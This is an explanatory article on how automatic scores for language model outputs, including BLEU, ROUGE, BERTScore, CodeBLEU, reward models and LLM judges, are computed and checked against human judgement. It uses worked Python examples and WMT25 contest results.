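# Evaluating language model outputs in specialised domains: word-overlap metrics and learned reward models

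## How is an automatic score tested against human judgement?

Language models write far more text and code than people can read and grade, so developers rely on programs that score the output automatically. Some of these are overlap metrics, which count the words an output shares with an answer already accepted as good. BLEU (2002) does this for translations, and ROUGE (2004) for summaries. Others are reward models, which are language models trained on human preferences, mostly so that another model can learn from their scores. Researchers test both kinds by measuring how well their scores agree with human judgement.

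A beginning Python programmer might ask how to remove the duplicates from a list and keep the items in their original order. One model recommends `list(set(items))` as the simplest way, explaining that a set cannot hold the same item twice and that sets have kept their items in insertion order since Python 3.7. Another model replies with only a line of code, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. The first reply is clear and friendly, but it is wrong because sets do not keep insertion order. Dictionaries have done so since Python 3.7, so the second reply is correct. A useful score has to rank the second reply above the first.

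### Four ways to score an output

An overlap metric compares an output with a reference, the accepted answer, by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) they share. Suppose the reference is "Use `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, because since Python 3.7 dictionaries keep the order in which items went in." A wrong explanation that repeats most of the last clause can easily score higher than the correct line of code alone, depending on how the metric treats short outputs. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) also describes the opposite failure, in which a paraphrase with the same meaning gets a low score. Later metrics such as BERTScore handle paraphrase better because they compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words, but a sentence and its negation may still get similar representations.

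A trained scorer is a model that developers have fitted to past human judgements. Translation researchers have built such metrics for years, and *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models do much the same job. To check this, Gehrmann ran a three-year-old translation metric, CometKiwi, on the hard part of a test for reward models. CometKiwi gave the higher score to the better translation in 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English pairs, the figures were 59% for CometKiwi and 77% for GPT-4o.

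An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an output, with no special training for the task. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gave the judge a news article, a summary and a description of the quality to rate, and asked for a digit from 1 to 5. The score was the average of the five digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Other researchers ask for a written verdict or a choice between two outputs. Wording matters a good deal, and Oliva and colleagues warn that polished but false text can score well. On the Python question, the score would depend largely on whether the judge model's information about sets is correct.

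The last option is to check the answers directly by running them. Given the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the right answer returns 3, 1, 2, while in standard Python the wrong one returns 1, 2, 3. This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose, but someone has to choose the test, and some tests miss the error. Both answers pass on the list 1, 2, 2, 3, for example. For mathematics problems, the equivalent is to compare the final answer with a known solution.

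### Turning ratings into a figure for agreement

To test an automatic score, researchers have people rate a set of outputs, score the same outputs automatically, and calculate a statistic for how well the two sets of numbers match. This is called meta-evaluation. It has the longest tradition in machine translation, where the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest between scorers. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes one round. For most of the 16 language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then set a slider between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect"). The organisers compared 48 automatic scorers with the results.

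The choice of statistic is less obvious than it looks. Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an automatic metric scores the same answers 10, 20, 90 and 30.

| Measure | What it captures | Value here | Value by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line | 0.47 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | the same, with every number replaced by its rank | 0.80 | 0 |
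| Kendall's τ | pairs in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, as a share of all pairs | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | the share of pairs in the right order | 83% | 50% |

The only error in the score's ranking is that the third answer is above the fourth. The other five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the pairwise accuracy is 83%. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1. All three correlations run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r is the lowest because the 90 lies so far from the line.

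The standard complaint against Pearson is that it is sensitive to outliers, and the WMT organisers prefer measures based on ranking, which ignore the size of differences. However, when *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) randomly split sets of ratings into halves a thousand times and checked whether both halves ranked the metrics alike, Pearson gave the most consistent rankings and Kendall the least. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that a constant offset doesn't affect any of these measures, so a score that puts every answer two points too high still correlates perfectly with human ratings.

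Pairwise accuracy requires the least work from human judges, who only have to say which of two outputs is better. It therefore suits reward models, which are trained on such preference pairs. Guessing scores 50% only if ties are rare or count as half. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) counts ties as errors, so a scorer that gave every output the same mark would get 0%.

The WMT organisers also check the chance level directly by testing scorers that lack information they should need. A scorer given the source text but not the translation ordered 47.6% of pairs of translation systems correctly, about what guessing would give. Another, which had no access to the source and so could not assess the translation's accuracy, reached 57.3%. Some of a scorer's margin over 50% may therefore come from how an output reads, regardless of its content.

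Raters who assign labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" can agree by chance. If two raters each accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 for those two raters and 1 for a pair who always agree.

### One output or a whole system

Agreement also depends on whether individual outputs or whole models are being ranked. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes a version of output-level agreement in which the researcher correlates scores with ratings across different models' outputs for one prompt, repeats this for every prompt and averages the correlations. For system-level agreement, the researcher first averages each model's scores and ratings, then calculates a single correlation between the mean scores and mean ratings across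 models.

A metric's accuracy on single prompts can differ greatly from its accuracy at ranking systems. If system A is better than system B, and a metric gives A's output the higher score on 60% of prompts, the metric is little better than a coin toss on any one prompt. But over 1,000 independent prompts, A should win about 600, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 15.5. The halfway mark of 500 is more than six standard deviations below that, so the probability that A fails to win a majority is about one in ten billion. With 100 prompts A wins a majority 97% of the time, and with ten prompts only 63%.

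However, the 60% has to favour the right system. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, separate the variance of an average score, which shrinks as prompts are added, from its bias, which does not. If a metric gives longer outputs higher scores and the worse system is wordier, 1,000 prompts will produce the wrong ranking with the same near-certainty. They propose having people rate a small sample and using those ratings to correct the automatic scores on the rest. When the unrated outputs greatly outnumber the rated ones, the share of human ratings this saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones for two systems on the same inputs. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the ratings, which is useful but still leaves most of the work to human raters.

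Real scorers also perform differently at the two levels. At WMT25, GPT-4.1 as a judge ranked first at system level, with 0.849 on a refined form of pairwise accuracy, but 18th on individual segments, with 0.489. The old overlap metric chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, ranked fourth at system level and second on segments. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and had no firm explanation; the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and there were fewer of them. A good system-level result therefore doesn't guarantee a good segment-level one, though these rankings are not enough to conclude that chrF is generally the better grader of single translations. According to Oliva and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE were both first validated only at system level.

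One weakness of system-level figures is that they often rest on very few systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) computes Spearman's ρ over three systems. Three systems can be ranked in six ways, so a random score has a one-in-six chance of getting a perfect 1.0.

### When the raters disagree

Noise in human ratings limits how well any automatic score can correlate with them. A perfect scorer would give each output the average rating from an endless supply of raters. The average from three or five actual raters varies around that value, so even the perfect scorer's correlation with it would fall short of 1. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows how to estimate this ceiling from the spread of ratings on each item, and that its square approximates the correlation between two separate rounds of rating by similar people. If two such rounds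 correlate at 0.49, the ceiling is about 0.7. Cumlin applied this to a program that predicts the sound quality of speech recordings. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the program's correlation with listeners' ratings was only 0.39, partly because noise in those ratings lowered the ceiling to 0.70, compared with 0.95 for the whole collection.

Averaging more raters makes the human score more reliable, which raises the highest correlation an automatic score can reach with it. When four people rated programs that models had written to reproduce an image, *Vision2Code* (2026) reported a reliability of 0.753 for a single rater and 0.924 for the average of all four. An automatic score can therefore agree with the average more closely than individual raters agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an LLM judge correlated at 0.698 with the average of four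 people who had labelled images, while each of the four correlated with the average of the other three at 0.587 to 0.657. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because an average of four is more reliable than an average of three, but the judge did at least as well as one more human rater would.

Comparisons like that one can make the model look better than it is, though. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines a dataset in which five people each judged whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, the human labels agreed with each other at 0.70 on a chance-corrected scale, and an LLM's labels agreed with the human majority at 0.72, so the model looked like a fair substitute. The paper then splits the items by how much the people agreed. On the most disputed items, the model's agreement with the majority was 0.37, while the people's agreement with each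 other was 0.04. But on the 58% of items where all five people gave the same label, the model gave a different one about 11% of the time. These mistakes are the hardest to excuse, and the overall figure hides them. Even random labels can look respectable on disputed items, because when two people disagree, a third label cannot agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

Checking one LLM judge against another doesn't help much. Gehrmann asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 whether summaries were faithful to their articles, and the two gave the same answer 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Both still did worse than a dedicated model trained on ratings for that task.

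The result also depends on which people give the ratings. Narayanan used 1,600 summaries that had each been rated by three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). The same judge correlated with the experts at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, and with the crowdworkers at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers agreed with one another at about 0.62, which suggests they weren't clicking at random. But their ratings varied with the article being summarised and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they were of little use for comparing systems. A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation either, because a model 64 times larger than the smallest one agreed far better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers, and the experts' own ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly.

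Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's marks before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The result also comes from a single dataset. Still, Narayanan cites a similar finding from a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, in which professional translators ranked translation systems quite differently from crowd raters.

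Expert labels can't be assumed correct either, because experts sometimes disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between subject experts fell from 93% to 60% on the texts where language models also disagreed with each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three specialists in empathic communication mostly agreed, but the paper advises against treating expert labels as ground truth because the remaining disagreements were reasonable.

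### What makes a domain specialised

In specialised domains, judging an output takes an expert. A lay reader can say whether a summary is pleasant to read, but not whether a drug dose is safe or a contract clause is enforceable. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) left crowdworkers out of its comparison for this reason. Expert time is expensive, so there are usually few ratings, and the noise in them matters more.

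An output can also match its reference in all but one word and be wrong because of that word. In the Python answers, the difference was between `set` and `dict`. In a prescription it might be between milligrams and micrograms, and in a contract between "may" and "shall".

A problem can have many correct answers. A programmer could also solve the duplicates problem with a loop that copies each item to a new list unless it has appeared before. That answer shares almost no wording with the reference but passes the same test.

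## How do BLEU and ROUGE compute a score?

BLEU and ROUGE split an output and a reference into tokens and count what the two have in common. Suppose the task is to write a line of Python that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The reference is `return max(x, 0)`, which returns the larger of x and 0. One model writes `return min(x, 0)`, which returns the smaller of the two and is wrong for every number except zero. Another writes `return x if x > 0 else 0`, which is correct.

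If every name, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, the three lines look like this:

- Reference: `return max ( x , 0 )` (7 tokens)
- Wrong output: `return min ( x , 0 )` (7 tokens)
- Correct output: `return x if x > 0 else 0` (8 tokens)

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) for machine translation. It first calculates precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

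| n-gram length | Wrong output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/7 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 4/6 | 0/7 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 0/6 |
| 4 | 2/4 | 0/5 |

In the wrong output, only `min` fails to match the reference. Two bigrams, two trigrams and two 4-grams contain `min`, and all the others match. The correct output shares `return`, `x` and `0` with the reference, but no two consecutive tokens.

The unigram precision is 3/8 because of a rule called clipping. The correct output contains `x` twice and `0` twice, but the reference contains each only once, so only one of each counts. Without clipping, the precision would be 5/8, and an output that repeated `return` eight times would have perfect unigram precision.

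BLEU then combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, in a geometric mean (their product, raised to the power of one quarter) and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Neither output is shorter than the reference, so BP is 1 for both. The wrong output gets (6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4), or about 0.64. The correct output gets 0 because at least one of its n-gram precisions is 0, which makes the whole product 0. Many papers multiply BLEU by 100, which would turn 0.64 into 64.

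*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case from a real model. The model had to join the strings a, b and c. It wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and has a second b in place of c, but the output still scored 48 out of 100.

BLEU includes a brevity penalty (BP) because precision alone favours short outputs. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For example, the output `max(x, 0)` leaves out `return`. All its n-grams occur in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. The output has six tokens and the reference has seven, so BP is e^(1 − 7/6), or 0.85. BLEU is therefore also 0.85, even though a Python function whose last line is `max(x, 0)` doesn't return the number it correctly calculates.

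BLEU can also use several references. It then counts an n-gram up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, and r is usually the length of the reference closest in length to the output. Adding a second correct reference, `return 0 if x < 0 else x`, raises the correct output's unigram precision from 3/8 to 7/8, and two of its seven bigrams now match. But the output still shares no trigram with either reference, so its score is still 0.

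### Single outputs and smoothing

Evtikhiev and colleagues point out that an output can get six of seven tokens right and still have a BLEU score of 0 if the fourth token is wrong. A seven-token line has four 4-grams, and all of them include the fourth token, so none match. For example, if the reference is `return max(x, 0)`, the output `return max(y, 0)` scores 0. The output `return min(x, 0)`, where the second token is wrong, loses only about a third of the full score.

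BLEU avoids most of these zeros by scoring a whole test set at once. It adds up the matches and the totals over all outputs before dividing. For a test set made up of `return max(y, 0)` and an exact copy of the reference, the pooled precisions are 13/14, 10/12, 7/10 and 4/8, which gives a BLEU of 0.72. Scoring the two lines separately and averaging gives 0.50. Papers have reported both kinds of score as "BLEU".

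For single outputs, researchers usually replace the zeros with small positive numbers, which is known as smoothing. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of doing this. Three of them give quite different results for the correct output:

- Replacing each zero match count with 0.1 gives a score of 0.04.
- The method in the official scoring script of the US standards institute NIST replaces successive zero counts with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives 0.07.
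- Adding 1 to both the matches and the totals for n = 2 to 4 gives 0.18. This also raises the wrong output from 0.64 to 0.70.

None of them comes close to reversing the order.

### ROUGE

Lin notes in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation at a large summarisation contest would have taken more than 3,000 hours of work. ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, adapts BLEU's n-gram matching to summaries. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output, which roughly measures how much of the important content the summary covers.

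ROUGE-1 counts single tokens and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Current software normally reports precision and an F-score alongside recall. With recall R and precision P,

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

where β sets how much recall matters. With β = 1, F is the harmonic mean 2PR / (P + R). In the contest for which Lin built the package, β was so large that only recall counted.

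| Measure | Wrong output: recall / precision / F | Correct output: recall / precision / F |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.38 / 0.40 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.38 / 0.40 |

ROUGE-1 recall is 6/7 for the wrong output and 3/7 for the correct one. ROUGE-L recall is the same, because the longest common subsequence with the reference is `return ( x , 0 )` for the wrong output and `return x 0` for the correct one. Neither metric requires matches to be adjacent, so the correct output gets some credit, but its score is only half that of the wrong one.

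In Lin's example of what ROUGE-L adds, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one bigram with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the candidate with the right meaning and 0.5 to the one that reverses it. However, ROUGE-L counts only one matching subsequence, so "the gunman police killed" scores no higher than "the gunman kill police", even though it contains two matching word pairs.

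Recall has the opposite weakness to precision, as it doesn't penalise padding. An output that copies a seven-token reference and adds ten unrelated tokens has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1, a precision of 7/17 and an F-score of 0.58. This mattered less in Lin's setting, where systems wrote summaries of roughly a set length, such as 100 words. A chatbot's answers can be any length, so it matters a good deal whether a paper reports recall or F-score.

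When there are several references, ROUGE scores the output against each one separately and keeps the best score. Lin's package repeats this with each reference left out in turn and averages the results. The references are often the only human summaries available, and leaving one out lets it be scored against the rest on the same terms as a machine's summary.

### Matching meanings with BERTScore

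BLEU and ROUGE treat synonyms as no more alike than opposites. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this in *BERTScore* by using BERT, a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar uses tend to get similar vectors.

BERTScore calculates the cosine similarity between the vectors for every reference token and every output token. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. BERTScore then pairs each reference token with its most similar output token and averages those similarities to get recall. Matching each output token to its most similar reference token gives precision in the same way, and F is the harmonic mean of the two. Several tokens may pair with the same one, so BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping.

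Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of contextual vectors with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence, though worse, repeats more of the reference's words. Contextual vectors can match "consumers" to "people" and "imported" to "foreign".

The same tolerance can be a problem for code. In the wrong output, six of the seven tokens are identical to the reference's and appear in almost identical contexts. If those six have a similarity of 1, and `max` and `min` have a similarity of only 0.5, recall is 6.5/7, or 0.93. The real similarity of `max` and `min` is probably higher, because programmers use the two functions in similar places. The correct output's recall depends on the model's vectors and can't be worked out by hand, but the output would have to match the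 reference very closely to score above 0.93.

An optional weighting can make the mismatch count for more. It gives each token a weight of −log(share of references that contain it), so a bracket found in every reference counts for almost nothing and a rare word counts for a lot. If `max` occurs in one reference in fifty, `0` in a quarter of them, `x` in half, and the other tokens in all of them, `max` carries about 65% of the total weight. Recall for the wrong output then falls to about 0.67, again assuming a similarity of 0.5. With a similarity of 0.95, it would still be 0.97.

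Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. With b at 0.8, a raw 0.93 becomes 0.65. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of outputs, but if a paper doesn't mention whether it rescaled, readers can't tell whether 0.65 is poor or quite good. The choice of model matters too. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve, and used different ones for English, Chinese and other languages.

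### Matching structure with CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, took a different route and added information about how programs work. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weight + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

BLEU_weight is unigram precision with the usual brevity penalty, but it counts the programming language's reserved words (such as `return`, `if` and `else`) five times as much as other tokens. Match_ast compares syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest. It is the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the output. Match_df does the same for data flow, the record of which variable each value comes from. Ren and colleagues first set all four weights to 0.25, then recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 after testing several combinations against programmers' ratings.

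The last two parts of CodeBLEU address weaknesses of BLEU. In one of the paper's examples, a function that should return the variable x returns y instead. It scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and has the same syntax tree as the reference, but its data flow differs. In another example, the output is correct and differs from the reference only in a variable's name. It scores 76 on BLEU and 88 on CodeBLEU.

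For the two outputs above, the parts work out as follows.

| Part | Wrong output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.64 | 0 |
| BLEU_weight | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Match_ast | 1 | 0 |
| Match_df | 1 | 1 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The keyword weighting raises the wrong output's precision, because its only reserved word, `return`, matches. `max` and `min` are ordinary function names in Python, so a mismatch between them gets the minimum weight. The correct output has two reserved words, `if` and `else`, that the reference lacks, so the weighting lowers its precision from 3/8 to 7/20.

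The syntax-tree part of the score is more misleading. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves of the tree, which hold the names, because they consider naming unimportant. That is sensible for variables, but it also removes the difference between `max` and `min`. What remains of the wrong output is identical to the reference, since both are a return statement containing a function call with two arguments. The correct output contains a condition and no function call, so it matches none of the reference's sub-trees, all of which either contain the call or lie inside it.

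Data flow cannot distinguish the two if `x` is the only variable, because in both its value comes from outside the line. A longer function would have more data flow to compare.

So the wrong output's score rises from 0.64 under BLEU to 0.96 under the recommended version of CodeBLEU. The correct output gains more, from 0 to 0.44, but nearly all of that comes from the data-flow part, which scores both outputs the same. The problem is clearest with the harmless renaming from earlier, where the function's input is named y and `return max(y, 0)` is correct. BLEU gives that line 0 and CodeBLEU gives it 0.89, which is still lower than the 0.96 for the wrong line, where `max` is replaced by its opposite, `min`.

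### Tokenisation and SacreBLEU

All these figures depend on how the code is split into tokens. Splitting only at spaces turns `return max(x, 0)` into three tokens: `return`, `max(x,` and `0)`. The wrong output then shares two single tokens with the reference but no bigrams, so its BLEU falls from 0.64 to 0. With only three tokens, even an exact copy of the reference has no 4-grams, so its 4-gram precision is zero divided by zero, and the software needs a rule for that case.

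A tokeniser that drops punctuation, which is reasonable for prose, changes the comparison in another way. The reference becomes `return max x 0` and the correct output becomes `return x if x 0 else 0`. Both outputs now have a ROUGE-1 recall of 3/4 and a ROUGE-2 recall of 1/3, so the wrong output no longer has higher recall. It still has a higher ROUGE-1 F-score, 0.75 against 0.55, because it is shorter.

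BLEU scores also depend on how the text is prepared. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output after preparing the text in several common ways. From German to English, the same translations scored 31.2 with one tokeniser and 33.0 with another. Over twelve language directions, the gap averaged about 1 point, larger than the improvement many papers reported. Ignoring capital letters raised the German-to-English score from 33.0 to 34.2. Adding a second reference translation for English to Finnish raised a score from 22.0 to 25.3.

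Readers often could not correct for this. Post checked seven influential papers and could not establish the exact set-up for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even the test set could differ without anyone noticing. For example, one popular English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

To address this, Post wrote SacreBLEU, a free program that downloads the standard references, takes the system's output as untokenised text and applies its own tokenisation to both, instead of leaving that choice to the user. It also prints a short code that authors can copy into their papers, which records settings such as the number of references, the smoothing method, the tokeniser and the program version. *TensorBLEU* (2025) still describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

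A standard tokeniser makes scores comparable but doesn't make them suitable for every kind of text. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the standard tokeniser, 13a, on chatbot answers and suspected that it works poorly on equations and on languages that don't put spaces between words.

Outside translation, practice has been less uniform. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) found several versions of BLEU in research on generating code comments, some computed for each sentence and some for the whole test set, which made results hard to compare. For ROUGE, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores. Thousands of papers had used non-standard ROUGE packages with bugs that produce incorrect scores.

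CodeBLEU has a similar ambiguity. The formula in Ren and colleagues' paper divides the weighted matches by the total weight of the output's tokens, which gives the 7/20 above. Evtikhiev and colleagues wrote their own implementation, and their worked example divides by the total weight of the reference's tokens instead. This raises the correct output's BLEU_weight from 0.35 to 0.64 (7/11), which adds 0.03 to the total score with the recommended weights and 0.07 with equal weights.

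## How closely do overlap scores follow human judgement?

Published correlations between BLEU and human judgement range from about 0.2 to above 0.95. The highest come from comparing the average scores of a few systems, and the lowest come from scoring outputs one at a time. A developer can often use BLEU to tell which of two translation systems is better, but it is little help in judging whether a particular line of code is correct.

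### BLEU's first test and its critics

In 2002, Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese-to-English translations. They averaged each system's scores and found a high Pearson correlation with the average human ratings. This suited developers of translation systems, who needed a quick way to check whether a change had helped.

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn objected that very different translations can have the same BLEU score, because the metric checks which n-grams occur but not where. Suppose the reference is "the appeal failed because it was filed late". The output "it was filed late so the appeal failed" means the same. Swapping its two clauses gives "the appeal failed so it was filed late", which reverses cause and effect. Both outputs have eight words and share seven words, five bigrams, three trigrams and one 4-gram with the reference, so both have a BLEU score of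 0.5.

One can cut any output wherever two neighbouring words don't occur together in the reference, then shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A sentence cut this way into ten different pieces has more than three million orderings that score at least as well as the original.

In 2018, Ehud Reiter reviewed published correlations between BLEU and human judgement. According to Evtikhiev and colleagues, he found that BLEU matches human judgement poorly for generated text other than translations, and concluded that researchers should use it only to evaluate translation systems. Reiter also found no support for using it on single texts. Dialogue is one of the worst cases because a question like "Are you free tonight?" has many good replies, most of which share no words, and a single reference contains only one of them.

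Even the good results for translation may be overstated. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in 2020 that one or two very weak systems can produce a high Pearson correlation almost by themselves. Suppose people give four systems average ratings of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives them 31, 30, 30 and 31. The correlation is 0, so the metric is useless for choosing between them. Adding a fifth system, with a human rating of 40 and a metric score of 15, raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric is no better at ranking the first four.

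### BLEU beside metrics trained on ratings

The main alternatives to BLEU in translation are metrics trained on human ratings. COMET-22 is a language model trained on ratings from earlier WMT contests. It takes the source text, the translation and a reference as input, while the related CometKiwi needs no reference. Lavie and colleagues ran both at WMT25, along with BLEU and several newer scorers. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

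| Scorer | Type | Ranking systems | Ranking systems, without tuned ones | Ranking single segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| chrF | overlap metric | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | overlap metric | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | similarity of vectors | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | trained, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
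| COMET-22 | trained, with reference | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel | trained, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | trained, without reference | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

The system-level figures are the refined pairwise accuracy described earlier, which also accounts for how certain each difference is. Plain pairwise accuracy gives nearly the same result. BLEU orders 77% of system pairs the same way people do, compared with 70% for COMET-22 and 85% for GPT-4.1.

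BLEU, a word-counting formula from 2002, surprisingly came out ahead of COMET-22, a model trained for the job. This is partly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, probably including COMET, and a metric is less reliable for judging systems tuned to it. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU did not change. The two then tied, which is still a weak result for COMET. The Sentinel scorer, which never sees the source, rose even more. Its design and training are similar to COMET's, so tuning may distort its scores in the same way.

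CometKiwi did worse than Sentinel at both levels, even though it uses both the source and the translation. It was one of the best reference-free metrics at the 2022 contest, but WMT25 had harder texts and a wider range of languages.

None of the scorers is good at ranking single segments. BLEU reaches 0.543 and COMET 0.539, a negligible difference, and Sentinel reaches 0.494 without any information about what the text should say. BLEU is also poor at detecting very bad translations. Some systems translated into Serbian in the Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic, and people gave many of the Serbian translations less than 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could identify these failures with the best possible cut-off. A second human annotator reached an F-score of 86%, the language model Claude 4 73%, and BLEU only 18%. BLEU's result is surprising, because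 a text in the wrong script should share almost no words with its reference. Perhaps BLEU also gives very low scores to many translations that people found acceptable, in which case no cut-off would separate them from the failures.

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a gain in BLEU has to be before people notice it. A lead of 0.87 points out of 100 is usually statistically significant, meaning that it would probably hold on a different sample of sentences. But it takes a lead of 3.0 points to be 80% confident that human ratings would also show a significant difference. A statistically significant gain of 1 or 2 points may therefore bring no visible gain in quality. The 3.0 figure is an average over many languages. For single language pairs, the threshold ranges from 1.4 points (Japanese to Chinese) to 11 (English to Spanish).

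The contest has since moved towards a task that BLEU can't do. In the first task of WMT26 (2026), scorers had to mark where each error begins and ends and how serious it is. The organisers planned to use only neural models as baselines, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, lists the contest's findings under the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They prompted openly available language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, and the scores matched human judgements at system level better than those from traditional neural metrics.

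### Summaries

ROUGE has a less settled record than BLEU, partly because it is several metrics. Lin validated it on news summaries from three years of the same contest, using the three usual correlations. Later researchers disagreed about which version to use. According to Oliva and colleagues, Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that ROUGE-1, the most popular version, was the weakest on news and ROUGE-4 the strongest. Cohan and Goharian (2016) got the best results on scientific articles with longer n-grams, particularly ROUGE-3. Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found that ROUGE-1 agreed best with people on another dataset.

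Some of these differences may be noise. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) found wide confidence intervals for the correlations between summary metrics and human ratings. If two versions of ROUGE have heavily overlapping intervals, either could easily rank first in a small study. The type of text matters as well. Liu and Liu (2008) found only a low correlation for summaries of meetings, even after allowing for the hesitations and false starts of spoken language.

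Agreement with human judgement also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, has separate ratings for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. ROUGE was designed to measure something close to relevance and does not directly measure the others. Take the reference "The drug reduced pain. It did not reduce fever." and the output "The drug reduced fever. It did not reduce pain." The output gets both facts wrong, but it contains exactly the same words, so its ROUGE-1 score is a perfect 1. Its ROUGE-L score of 0.78 and ROUGE-2 score of 0.63 are still high. Putting the sentences of a good summary in random order would also leave ROUGE-1 unchanged, even if it made the summary hard to follow.

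ROUGE can correlate with ratings of consistency or fluency because systems that are bad at one thing are often bad at others. But the correlation depends on which systems are in the study, and it can disappear when they all write fluently and differ mainly in how often they get facts wrong.

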